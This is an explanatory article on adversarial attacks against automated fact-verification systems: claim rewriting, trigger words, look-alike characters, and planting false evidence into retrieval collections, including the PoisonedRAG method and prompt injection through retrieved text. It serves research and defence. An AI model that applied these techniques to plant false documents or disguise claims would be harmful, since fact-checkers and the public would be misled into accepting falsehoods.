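# Adversarial attacks on automated fact verification through manipulated evidence

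## How a fact-verification system reaches a verdict, and where an attacker can interfere

Automated fact verification uses software to decide whether a body of text supports or refutes a written claim. Newsrooms and fact-checking organisations do this work by hand, and Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) report in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* that a professional may need several hours or even days to check one claim. Software could check far more claims, but people who want a false claim to pass can try to manipulate it. Researchers study this problem through adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to a system's input that make it return a wrong verdict. Some attacks reword the claim, while others change the texts that the system consults by adding false ones, rewriting existing ones or hiding true ones.

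### From claim to verdict

*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the false claim "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010" as a test case. To check this claim, a system needs an evidence collection, the body of texts it can search. This may be a fixed archive, such as a stored copy of Wikipedia, or the open web.

The collection is too large to read in full for each claim, so a component called the retriever selects the few most relevant texts. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built an early and influential system whose retriever matches words. It scores each Wikipedia page by the words the page shares with the claim, giving rare words more weight. It keeps the five best pages, ranks their sentences by the same kind of score, and passes on the best five sentences. Newer retrievers convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts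 with similar meanings have similar embeddings. They then pick the texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. For the film claim, a good retriever returns the sentence "Reign Over Me is a 2007 American drama film".

A second component, the verifier, takes the claim and the retrieved texts and gives a verdict, usually Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Information. It does this by judging entailment. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would normally infer the second. A reader who accepts that the film dates from 2007 would infer that it was not made in 2010, so the verdict is Refuted. If the sentence had given the year as 2010, the verdict would be Supported. If it had named only the director, the verifier should answer Not Enough Information. Some systems also write a short explanation of the verdict, called a justification.

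Entailment in this sense is looser than logical proof, so annotators need a standard for judging it. Thorne and colleagues asked their annotators whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim true or false. They advised annotators to choose Not Enough Information for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence only calls her a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships.

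Retrieval was the weaker part of that early system. The five pages it selected contained complete evidence for 55.30% of the claims that could be settled, and the five sentences it selected did so for only 44.22%. When the researchers supplied the right sentences, the entailment component labelled 80.82% of claims correctly. The full system labelled 50.91% of test claims correctly, but it gave both the right label and the right evidence for only 31.87%. Later systems score much higher, but they too can reach a correct verdict from the wrong texts.

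The whole procedure fits in one line. Write *c* for the claim, *E* for the evidence collection, *R*(*c*, *E*) for the texts that the retriever selects, and *V* for the verifier. Then:

verdict = *V*(*c*, *R*(*c*, *E*))

The verdict depends on the actual state of the world only through *E* and, if the verifier is a language model, through what the model retained from its training.

### What "Supported" means

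A verdict of Supported describes how a claim relates to the retrieved texts. It establishes the claim's truth only if those texts are true and the verifier has judged the entailment correctly. If an attacker changes the year in the one sentence about *Reign Over Me* from 2007 to 2010, a verifier that judges entailment perfectly must return Supported for a claim that dates the film to 2010. Improving its judgment of entailment would not help, because the verifier has done its task correctly and the error is in the evidence.

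Thorne and colleagues, who defined the task, avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth checking against. Guo and colleagues recommend "supported" and "refuted" because in many cases the system does not assess the evidence itself. They observe that most approaches implicitly assume a trusted source and define veracity "as coherence with the evidence". Likewise, in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), evidence documents "are assumed to be factual" and must therefore come from a trustworthy source.

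Figures in *ClaimCheck* (2025) suggest that GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024, had too little knowledge of its own to make up for bad evidence. On 500 real-world claims, it reached 53.2% accuracy without any evidence, while InFact, a fact-checking system built on the same model, reached 72.4% with a stored collection of web pages. Always answering "Refuted" would have scored higher than GPT-4o without evidence, since 61.0% of the claims carry that label. Stronger models surely contain more knowledge, but fact-checkers often face claims about recent events, where that knowledge is least useful.

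### Three benchmarks and what they take for granted

FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, is the benchmark that Thorne and colleagues released alongside their system. Annotators wrote single-fact claims from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. They then altered the claims in six ways, for instance by negating them or swapping one entity for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence labelled each claim against Wikipedia and marked the sentences that supported or refuted it. The dataset contains 185,445 claims, and 16.82% of them need evidence from more than one sentence.

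FEVER takes both its claims and its labels from Wikipedia, so an error in the encyclopedia can become a "correct" answer. The guidelines warned annotators that some of the text might be inaccurate but told them, "It is not your job to fact check the information". Wikipedia pages also sometimes contradict each other. While examining their system's errors, the researchers found that one page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another ranked it 42nd. These problems don't matter for a benchmark meant to test reading and search, and FEVER is still heavily used. Cen and colleagues ran their attacks on it, and *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) also used it in its experiments.

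SciFact applies fact verification to scientific papers. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, assembled 1,409 claims, mostly biomedical, and 5,183 abstracts to check them against. Annotators wrote the claims from citation sentences, in which one paper reports what another found. The dataset uses a source's reputation as a proxy for its truth. The researchers drew their starting articles from a curated list of well-regarded journals, such as *Nature* and *JAMA*, and required at least ten citations. They also expected a cited article to support the claim unless the citing authors had made a mistake, so an expert wrote negated claims to provide examples of refutation.

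SciFact's labels are narrower in scope than FEVER's because each applies only to one claim paired with one abstract. *SciFact-Open* (2022), a later extension, keeps that definition. Wadden and colleagues point out that a verdict on the claim as a whole would take a systematic review by a team of experts. In SciFact, no claim has both supporting and refuting abstracts, but findings in the wider literature can conflict. When they ran their system on claims about COVID-19, it returned one abstract in favour of the antiviral combination lopinavir/ritonavir and another that reported its failure. Where findings conflict like this, a fabricated abstract could pass for ordinary scientific disagreement.

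*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) comes closest to the working conditions of a fact-checker. It contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. Annotators broke each investigation into questions and answered them from web pages, using a search tool that showed only pages dated before the claim. The date limit is meant to keep later articles from giving the answer away, but a few still get through because search engines sometimes misdate pages. The dataset adds a fourth verdict to the usual three, for conflicting evidence and for claims that mislead by leaving out context.

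The evidence in AVeriTeC comes from the open web. The researchers flagged search results from known misinformation sites but allowed annotators to use them, because tracing a claim to an untrustworthy site is a legitimate way to debunk it. 85 answers rely on a flagged source. The researchers write that the labels "relate only to the evidence recovered by annotators". The dataset includes a store of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim so that experiments can be repeated. He, Li and colleagues (2025), who use this store for attacks in *FACT2FICTION*, count 397,491 sources in it, including platforms where anyone can post.

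### The attacker's points of access

Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, objected that benchmarks like FEVER assume the evidence collection contains no false information. A deployed checker has to rely on current reporting, which may repeat the misinformation it is checking. Wikipedia can be unreliable too. They cite its Croatian edition, which had a nationalist bias for at least ten years.

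An attacker can exploit each part of the formula above. They can choose the wording of a claim by writing the social media post that contains it, and alter the evidence collection by publishing or editing a page. They may also have the verifier's code and trained parameters, or only be able to submit claims and read the answers. They can use that access to learn which evidence will change its verdict, without modifying the verifier itself. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), lists 38 attacks on claims, 13 on evidence, and a smaller group that constructs misleading claim–evidence pairs.

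Researchers disagree about which kind of access is realistic. Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), who study reworded claims in *DECEIVE-AFC*, argue that attackers can rarely control the evidence when a system searches the live web. But He and colleagues conclude the opposite, because a system that builds its collection from the open web will pick up whatever people post there. Both views have merit, since an attacker cannot dictate what a search engine returns but can publish pages for it to find. Control over the claim is also limited. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) note in *Fact-Saboteurs* that a claim may spread in words other than the attacker's, so the attacker does not control the version that someone finally checks.

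Abdelnabi and Fritz classify attacks on evidence along four dimensions: target, constraints, capabilities and knowledge.

The target is what the attacker wants to happen to the evidence. In planting, the attacker adds or rewrites evidence so that it backs the desired verdict. In camouflaging, the attacker alters true evidence so that the system can no longer find or use it. Successful planting tends to turn Refuted into Supported, while camouflaging mostly pushes the verdict towards Not Enough Information.

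Three constraints limit what the attacker may change. The first, context, is how much of the original information an altered sentence must keep to escape notice. The second is the poisoning budget, the number or share of texts that the attacker may add. The third is whether the attacker can replace existing texts or only add new ones. Anyone with a website can add a text, but overwriting an original takes editing rights or a break-in.

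Abdelnabi and Fritz tested both replacing evidence and adding to it on KGAT, a neural verification model, using FEVER claims. Before any attack, KGAT labelled 89.0% of supported claims and 71.2% of refuted claims correctly. One camouflaging method swaps characters in the evidence for others that look identical to a human reader. Accuracy on supported claims fell to 39.7% when the altered sentences replaced the originals, but only to 88.3% when they were added, because the intact originals were still available. Planting sentences rewritten to agree with a false claim worked almost as well by addition, which lowered accuracy on refuted claims to 51.2%, compared with 49.2% by replacement. The planting result is more worrying for the open web, because nearly everyone can add content there.

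Capabilities are the tools the attacker needs, such as a language model to write the false text or a retriever to find the sentences to alter. Many attacks also use a proxy verifier, a stand-in for the target that the attacker uses to test evidence before planting it.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. A white-box attacker can inspect the internals of the component under attack, while a black-box attacker cannot. Abdelnabi and Fritz varied the attacker's access to the retriever but always withheld the target's verifier. In the look-alike character attack, accuracy on supported claims fell to 39.6% when the attacker had the target's own retriever, to 40.6% with a separately trained copy, and to 43.1% with a retriever of a different and weaker design. Keeping the retriever secret therefore preserved at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. However, the attacker's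 and target's models were trained on the same dataset in these tests, and a system trained on private data might be harder to imitate.

"Black-box" attackers also differ in how much they can learn about the target. The attacker in *AtomEval* gets no feedback from it. Ou and colleagues refine their claims against a surrogate system and then try them on others. He and colleagues let the attacker query the target beforehand and read its verdict and justification. This helps considerably when the target is an agentic fact-checker, in which a language model plans the check and splits the claim into questions.

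### Measuring an attack

Studies report the damage in several ways, and the figures are easy to confuse. The oldest measure is the accuracy drop: the share of correct verdicts before the attack minus the share afterwards, in percentage points. It does not show what the wrong verdicts were. He and colleagues use three more specific measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of targeted claims for which the system returns the verdict the attacker wants.
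- The system fail rate is the share of targeted claims for which the attack leads to any wrong verdict, including Not Enough Information.
- The successful injection rate is the share of retrieved texts that the attacker planted.

The system fail rate can never be lower than the attack success rate, because every verdict the attacker wants is wrong. The injection rate has no fixed relation to either. An invented example with ten false claims shows how much the three rates can differ. The correct verdict is always Refuted, the attacker wants Supported, and the system retrieves five texts per claim.

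| Claims | Verdict before attack | Verdict after attack | Planted texts among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Refuted | Supported | 2 each |
| 4 and 5 | Refuted | Not Enough Information | 3 each |
| 6 to 8 | Refuted | Refuted | 4 each |
| 9 | Supported | Supported | 3 |
| 10 | Not Enough Information | Supported | 3 |

The same attack produces four different numbers, depending on what is measured. Accuracy falls from eight in ten to three in ten, a drop of 50 percentage points. Among the eight claims the system judged correctly before the attack, the attacker gets the desired verdict on three, an attack success rate of 37.5%, and the system errs on five, a fail rate of 62.5%. Of the 40 texts retrieved for these eight claims, 24 (60%) are planted, and they are most common in claims 6 to 8, where the attack failed.

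Experimental results also show a gap between retrieval and attack success. He et al. planted texts amounting to 1% of each claim's stored collection, about eight texts on average. In InFact, planted texts made up only 25.4% of what the system retrieved, yet the attack success rate was 46.0% and the fail rate 65.3%. In DEFAME, another agentic system, the planted share was much higher, at 64.8%, but the success rate was lower, at 42.4%, as was the fail rate, at 55.8%. This kind of attack requires a false text to be retrieved, but the number of planted texts retrieved is a poor predictor of how many verdicts will flip.

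The rates exclude claims 9 and 10 because the system had not judged either correctly before the attack. The attacker therefore did not cause the wrong verdict of Supported on claim 9. Counting all ten claims would raise the attack success rate to 50% and the fail rate to 70%, but part of both figures would be the system's ordinary error. For this reason, many studies count only claims that the system first judged correctly. This rule also excludes some real effects of an attack, such as the change in claim 10's verdict from uncertain to plainly false.

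The choice of denominator also changes how large a result looks. On the surrogate checker that Ou and colleagues used to develop their attack, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 57.4%, a drop of 33.1 percentage points. They report an attack success rate of 36.6%, which is the drop divided by the original accuracy.

Papers also define "attack success rate" differently. Cen and colleagues count any attack that changes a correct Refuted verdict to another verdict, so their rate corresponds to the system fail rate of He and colleagues. Ou and colleagues use only two verdicts, true and false, so a wrong verdict is always the one the attacker wants. Both groups also consider an attack valid only if the reworded claim still asserts what the original did. Attacks on evidence do not need this condition because they leave the claim unchanged.

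Attacking only the claims a verifier initially got right also makes systems harder to compare. In *AtomEval*, a verifier built on the language model Gemma-7B got 375 of the 400 false claims right before the attack, and one built on the older and smaller BERT got 331. Each was then attacked only on the claims it had got right. The attack's success rate against the BERT verifier therefore leaves out the 69 claims it had already got wrong, which may make that verifier look more robust. Liu and colleagues note that research on claim attacks still lacks a universal evaluation framework with standard models, metrics and limits on what the attacker may change. Until there is one, two published success rates are comparable only if the studies used the same rules for which claims to count and which wrong verdicts to treat as successes.

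## Altered claims checked against honest evidence

Claim perturbation means changing the wording or structure of a claim so that the system errs. The attacker does not add, hide or alter any of the evidence that the system can search.

One way to alter a claim is to reword it without changing its meaning. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) reworded the false claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" as "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt". The Wikipedia evidence in FEVER refutes both versions, since it gives Peter Yates as the film's director and Philip D'Antoni as its producer.

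The other way is to write a new claim that takes harder reasoning to check, because it combines facts from several pages or requires arithmetic. One team in a 2019 competition replaced dates such as "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005". The same change turns "*Bullitt* came out in 1968" into "*Bullitt* came out 4 years before 1972". The same sentence of evidence still settles the claim, but the verifier now has to subtract. The new claim may also differ in meaning from the old one, as long as it carries the right label. For example, the same team changed "in 2001" to the vaguer "between 1999 and 2003".

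### Which altered claims count

If an attacker inserts "not" into the false claim about *Bullitt*, the claim becomes true. A verifier that answers Supported is then right, but a test that keeps the old label will record an error. Ungrammatical claims are also a problem, because a wrong verdict does little to help an attacker persuade readers if they can't understand the claim. An attack therefore counts only if the altered claim is grammatical and correctly labelled.

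Automatic methods often break this rule. Thorne and colleagues wrote a rule that turns "X is a Y" into "There is a Y called X". It usually works, but it also turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". They proposed two measures that take such mistakes into account. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the score of system *s* on the claims that attack *a* produces, and let *k*(*a*) be the share of those claims that are correct. Then:

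potency(*a*) = *k*(*a*) × (the average of 1 − *f*(*s*, *a*) over all systems *s*)

resilience(*s*) = (the sum of *k*(*a*) × *f*(*s*, *a*) over all attacks *a*) / (the sum of *k*(*a*) over all attacks *a*)

The researchers scored attacks on potency and systems on resilience. For *f*, they used the FEVER score, which is the share of claims that a system labels correctly, with the right evidence also required when the label is Supported or Refuted.

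In their own experiment, they tested the four best systems from the first FEVER competition and two baselines. One attack used 61 hand-written rules like the one above. The six systems scored 56.36%, 48.85%, 45.25%, 31.53%, 20.72% and 18.32% on its claims. The average was 36.84%, which is 63.16 points short of a perfect score. In a sample of about 100 claims, 89.5% were correct, so the attack's potency is 0.895 × 63.16 = 56.53%.

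The system that scored 48.85% was NSMN, the winner of that first competition. It also faced three sets of claims from SEARs, a method that learns rewriting rules from paraphrases that change a model's answer, and one set from a program that swaps in synonyms and translates the claim into another language and back. Its resilience is:

(0.895 × 48.85 + 0.625 × 47.85 + 0.55 × 53.35 + 0.50 × 64.56 + 0.34 × 39.44) / (0.895 + 0.625 + 0.55 + 0.50 + 0.34) = 51.09%

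The synonym program looked like the strongest attack, with an average shortfall of 65.64 points. But only 34% of its claims were correct, which reduced its potency to 22.32%, the lowest of all.

Potency includes the systems' ordinary errors, so even unaltered FEVER claims had a potency of 43.46%, and the hand-written rules added only about 13 points. Multiplying by the correctness rate also assumes that systems err equally often on correct and incorrect claims. If most of the "errors" come from mislabelled claims, potency still overstates the attack's effectiveness.

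Cen and colleagues avoid the second problem by checking each rewritten claim individually. Their program breaks the original claim into its component facts and tests whether the rewrite still asserts all of them. In the most extreme case, rewrites that left out or weakened details had a raw success rate of 78.40% (294 of 375 attacked claims), but only one claim (0.27%) both fooled the verifier and kept its meaning. The check agreed with human judges on 87.5% of a 400-claim sample, and errors at that rate can't explain such a large gap.

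### The FEVER 2.0 competition

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in three rounds. Teams built verifiers, other teams wrote claims to break them, and the builders could then repair their systems. The attackers could test 50 claims at a time, twice a day, on eight systems. The organisers checked the submitted claims for correctness.

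All eight systems did much worse on these claims than on the ordinary test. The best of them on the ordinary test, DOMLIN, had a FEVER score of 68.46% there and a resilience of 35.82%. Claims that needed arithmetic or several steps were especially hard:

- On 94 claims with altered dates, systems chose the right label 34.18% of the time on average.
- On 24 claims that combined several steps with reasoning about time, the figure was 24.48%.
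- On 38 claims that required chains of comparisons between the sizes of geographic regions, it was 16.12%, about half what random guessing among three labels would give. No system found both the right label and the right evidence for any of them.

Another nine claims restated Wikipedia sentences in words taken from unrelated texts. The systems labelled these claims correctly 43.06% of the time but never found the right evidence. The samples are small, but the failures were consistent across systems.

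Papelo had the highest resilience, at 37.31%, although its ordinary FEVER score of 57.36% was lower than every other system's except the baseline's. It also had the highest resilience in the earlier six-system experiment, where Thorne and colleagues found that it mostly answered Not Enough Information on claims altered by the hand-written rules. The FEVER score requires no evidence for that label, so a system can earn a high resilience score partly by declining to decide. That is safer than endorsing a false claim, but it still gives attackers what they want if they only aim to prevent a refutation.

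Only one team entered the repair round. It added arithmetic rules for dates and a better search for claims that draw on several pages. These changes raised its system's resilience from 32.92% to 36.61%. The system's ordinary score also rose slightly.

### Trigger words and give-away phrases

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, searched for single "trigger" words that change a verifier's verdict when placed in front of almost any claim. They attacked a verifier built on the language model RoBERTa and gave it the right evidence for supported and refuted claims. The search is a white-box attack because it uses the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input.

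F1 measures performance from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections. In the first results, the ten best triggers for turning Supported into Refuted cut F1 on supported claims from 0.938 to an average of 0.060. But the strongest triggers included "nothing", "nobody" and "neither", which can reverse a claim's meaning, so the verifier was often right to change its answer.

They therefore repeated the search with a second model that favoured words preserving the claim's meaning. F1 on supported claims then fell only to 0.702, a drop little more than a quarter as large as the original. Across all verdicts, F1 fell from 0.866 to 0.763, compared with 0.602 in the original search, which ignored meaning.

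A word added to the front of a sentence also looks odd, so the researchers trained GPT-2, another 2019 language model, to write complete claims around the triggers. The verifier's F1 was 0.635 on 156 claims written with the meaning-preserving triggers. Human annotators rated the claims as mostly coherent, but the claims often didn't match their intended labels. The generator's F1 against those labels was only about 0.61, so people still had to label the claims.

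A single word can sway a verifier that has learned to associate it with a verdict. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that training on FEVER encourages such associations. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict verdicts from the claims alone. It reached 61.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 33.3%, and came within about 8 points of NSMN, which also used the evidence.

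The cause was that annotators used negation to make claims false. Of the training claims containing "did not", 83% were labeled Refuted, as were 90% of those containing "yet to", so a verifier could do well by spotting these phrases. World knowledge seems to have mattered less, since a simpler claim-only model scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones.

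To remove the shortcut, Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set. They began with a claim and its evidence, such as the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence saying so. They then wrote a second pair in which both call him American. Each evidence sentence supports its own claim and refutes the other. Matching each claim with each sentence gives four pairs, so the 239 original pairs became 956. Every claim appears once as Supported and once as Refuted, so a model cannot infer the label from the claim's wording alone.

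| Verifier | Accuracy on FEVER development claims | Accuracy on the new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy, so the verifiers retained only a small advantage from reading the evidence. Schuster and colleagues attribute the fall to cues in the wording, but this may be only part of the explanation. When they reweighted the training data so that give-away phrases no longer predicted a label, accuracy on the new pairs rose by only 3.4 points for ESIM and 3.3 for BERT. Much of the new evidence is also deliberately false. A model that had learned from Wikipedia that Tim Roth is English might discount a sentence calling him American. That would lower its score on this test but could help it against planted evidence.

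### Small edits and language models

*FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) extended these tests to larger language models, applying 17 kinds of edit to the 9,999 claims in a FEVER test set. Some were everyday variations, such as contractions, typing errors and numbers written as words. Others replaced letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets, or with digits and symbols, a style known as LEET. The attacker had no access to the models, and the evidence stayed the same.

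They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and compared them with a BERT model trained on FEVER. For each language model, the table gives accuracy with or without a few worked examples in the prompt, whichever worked better on unaltered claims. The look-alike and LEET rows use the stronger of two versions of each edit.

| Edit to the claim | BERT | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
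| None | 94.01% | 66.63% | 83.82% | 77.44% |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 81.35% | 63.19% | 81.22% | 74.26% |
| Typing errors | 75.03% | 59.03% | 78.18% | 72.10% |
| Look-alike characters | 70.87% | 51.18% | 69.65% | 66.66% |
| LEET | 48.65% | 38.20% | 42.98% | 50.89% |

Mistral and Gemma handled everyday variations in claims fairly well, but not heavily disguised claims. Asking Mistral to reason step by step did not help against LEET, where it scored 42.70%. BERT scored highest on unaltered claims, but synonyms and typing errors lowered its score more than they lowered the language models' scores.

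Some of BERT's drops in accuracy are hard to interpret. Contractions, expansions, synonyms and numbers written as words each reduced its accuracy to between 81.3% and 81.9%. These edits have little in common, and many claims contain nothing for them to change, so part of the drop may come from something else that the altered test sets share. Some edits also change the claim's meaning. One example replaces "good" with "nice" in the film title *A Good Day to Die Hard*, and random shuffling can swap a sentence's subject and object.

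Training BERT on LEET claims raised its accuracy on the stronger version of LEET from 48.65% to 77.12%, while its accuracy on clean claims stayed at 93.01%. Adding altered examples to Mistral's instructions reduced the success rate of LEET attacks from 48.72% to 39.05% but made the model more vulnerable to several other edits. An operator can train BERT against known edits this way, but an attacker can switch to others.

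### Rewriting claims for checkers that search the web

Unlike the verifiers in *FACTEVAL*, the three systems that Ou and colleagues attacked have to find evidence. HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME use language models to search the open web. Ou and colleagues consider it more realistic for an attacker to control claims than evidence. They used 1,642 real-world claims from the MOCHEG dataset, about half of them true and half false.

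Their program, DECEIVE-AFC, uses GPT-4o to rewrite a claim and a search-enabled version of the same model as a surrogate checker. If the surrogate still gives the right verdict, the program revises the claim or changes its approach, for up to ten rounds. It has three broad approaches:

- It can make the claim harder to search for, for example by replacing names with descriptions and common words with rare ones.
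- It can make the claim harder to interpret, with nested clauses, double negatives or irrelevant but true statements.
- It can turn a single fact into a chain of relations that the system must resolve one at a time.

The rewritten claims transferred from the surrogate to all three systems.

| System | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy on rewritten claims | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
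| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% |

Since the claims are almost evenly divided between true and false, LEMMA and DEFAME performed close to chance. Four of the edits from *FACTEVAL* were much less effective against the same systems, succeeding 4.3% to 12.1% of the time. HiSS refused to judge so many LEET claims that the researchers left that result out.

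The value of these figures depends on whether the rewritten claims kept their original meaning. During refinement, DECEIVE-AFC required a high similarity score and entailment in both directions between the original and the rewrite. For the final count, the researchers accepted a lower similarity score and required only that the two claims did not contradict each other. People then checked the claims that passed only the looser test. This is reasonable because automatic measures can reject good paraphrases, but it means the result depends partly on human judgment.

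In a further experiment, the researchers switched off the check on meaning during refinement. The surrogate's verdict then changed slightly more often, on 43.3% of claims instead of 42.1%. But the rate of valid successes fell from 36.6% to 23.1%, because many more of the rewrites had changed the original claim's meaning.

### Reading, search or the benchmark

A verifier may misjudge an altered claim because of poor reading or poor search, and supplying the right evidence by hand helps show which. Thorne and colleagues did this for two simple verifiers in 2019. The hand-written rules reduced one verifier's accuracy from 82.38% to 62.56% and the other's from 83.58% to 60.66%, so both misread altered claims even with the evidence they needed. NSMN searched for its own evidence, and the share of the right evidence it found fell by only 6.45 points, but its label accuracy fell by 19.92 points.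 Most of the rules reorder a sentence or add common words, which hardly affects a search based on matching words.

Newer verifiers also make errors on altered claims. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* rewrote claims with rhetorical techniques from propaganda and gave the correct evidence to verifiers built on RoBERTa, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A randomly chosen technique reduced accuracy on FEVER by up to 17.9 points. When the attacker could query the verifier and pick the most damaging of 15 versions of each claim, accuracy fell to between 12.7% and 16.4%.

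The second result probably overstates the danger. The researchers kept any technique that preserved the label in more than 80% of the rewrites they sampled. Fewer than 1.5% of the rewrites reversed the label, but others may have become too vague to verify. An attacker who always picks the most damaging version will tend to pick rewrites whose original label no longer applies.

Search can fail independently of reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which one retriever found 90% of relevant documents for the original FEVER claims but 72.2% after the claims were rewritten in conversational English. Search failures probably also contribute to the losses under DECEIVE-AFC, but the DECEIVE-AFC experiment can't show how much because the attack targets both search and reasoning. Successful attacks changed the systems' justifications more than failed ones did, which failures in either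 search or reasoning could explain.

They also note that their surrogate often finds published fact-checks that contain the original claim and its verdict. Unusual wording may simply keep it from finding them. New claims that nobody has checked have no published verdict to find, so the surrogate's loss of accuracy may be weak evidence about such claims.

The defect that Schuster and colleagues found in FEVER has a recent parallel. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on four datasets without adversarial attacks. On ClimateCheck, a set of social media claims about the climate, a model given only the claims reached 61.8% accuracy and beat systems that retrieved evidence. On SciFact, the best evidence-based system reached 70.2%, while the trained claim-only models scored below 47%. Verifiers can therefore gain more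 from a claim's wording on some datasets than on others. If altering a claim lowers accuracy on ClimateCheck, the cause could be the loss of a verbal cue rather than a failure to read the evidence.

Usmanova and colleagues also found that replacing retrieved evidence with the correct evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, so retrieval is a serious weakness for ordinary claims even without an attack.

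The results point to a weakness in reading, though mostly in small or old models. The language models tested with fixed evidence had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the surrogate in DECEIVE-AFC ran on a version of GPT-4o. Current models can easily subtract four from 2005 and understand text despite most typing errors, so many of the older attacks would probably fail against them. Attacks on search are likely to keep working for longer, because even a model that reads well can't use a page that the retriever never returned. However, a stronger model could recover some of those pages by restoring plain names and common words before it searches.

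## False documents inserted into the evidence collection

An attacker can also leave the claim unchanged and plant evidence that supports the verdict they want. The planted text can be a whole document or a sentence added to an existing document.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call this practice "knowledge corruption" in *PoisonedRAG*, while the survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) calls it "evidence corpus poisoning".

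### Honest errors, injected orders and poisoned training data

In the formula verdict = *V*(*c*, *R*(*c*, *E*)), planting changes only *E*, the evidence collection. Some other problems look similar but work differently.

*E* also contains honest errors, such as Wikipedia's conflicting rankings of Pakistan's economy, and these can mislead a verifier as planted text can. Honest errors are scattered across topics, whereas an attacker chooses the claim, writes text to match it and can add several texts that agree with each other.

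Prompt injection also reaches the system through retrieved text, but that text contains instructions for the language model, such as to return a particular verdict. Planted evidence instead contains a false statement, which the verifier treats as a fact. It can therefore fool older verifiers that only classify texts and could not follow an instruction. Prompt injection is a weak attack on systems that search, according to He and colleagues, because an instruction has little in common with the search query and the retriever rarely selects it. An attacker can partly overcome this by including the target question in the instruction. When Zou and colleagues did so, the injected texts made up 73% of the retrieved texts and the attack succeeded on 62% of questions.

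Poisoned training data changes the verifier *V* itself. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) studied a borderline case in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*. They added five false sentences per claim to a verifier's training evidence but left the evidence it searched during testing clean. On one dataset with six possible verdicts, the verifier's F1 fell from 0.280 to 0.148, although the false sentences made up only 7.4% of the training evidence. The paper describes this as contamination of the evidence, but deleting the false sentences after training would not repair the verifier, whereas deleting planted evidence restores the original verdict.

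### Two conditions for success

Planting works only if the retriever selects a planted text and that text then sways the verdict. If *A* is the set of planted texts, the retriever now searches *E* and *A* together, and the chance of success is:

P(success) = P(the retriever selects a text from *A*) × P(the verifier gives the attacker's verdict, if it does)

This holds for claims that the system would otherwise judge correctly. If the retriever selects nothing from *A*, the verifier receives the same texts as before, so *A* does not cause a new error.

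PoisonedRAG, an attack designed by Zou and colleagues, targets retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question from retrieved texts. For the attack to work, the retriever must select the false text, and the text must lead the model to a false answer. These two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but offers no false answer, while a persuasive false passage may share too little with the question to be retrieved.

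PoisonedRAG builds each false document from two pieces of text. The first is a short passage, written by a language model, that states the false answer. The attacker checks that a model reading only this passage repeats that answer. The second piece makes the whole document resemble the question. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself as the second piece, while one who has the retriever's parameters can optimise the wording.

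The main test used 100 questions and a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The researchers planted five texts per question, and the retriever selected five texts for the language model PaLM 2 to read. They compared their method with texts that met only one of the conditions:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
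| Meaningless text optimised for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
| Meaningless text optimised to produce the false answer | 0% | 2% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The first three kinds of text each fail one condition completely and almost never succeed. The false passage alone does fairly well because it is on the right topic. On HotpotQA, a second set of questions, it filled 99% of the retrieved places and succeeded every time, so an attacker does not always need the extra piece.

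A planted text can work even when it is outnumbered. The attack succeeded on 48% of questions when one of the five retrieved texts was planted, and on 84% when three were. These rates include questions that the system got wrong even without an attack, about 30% of the total.

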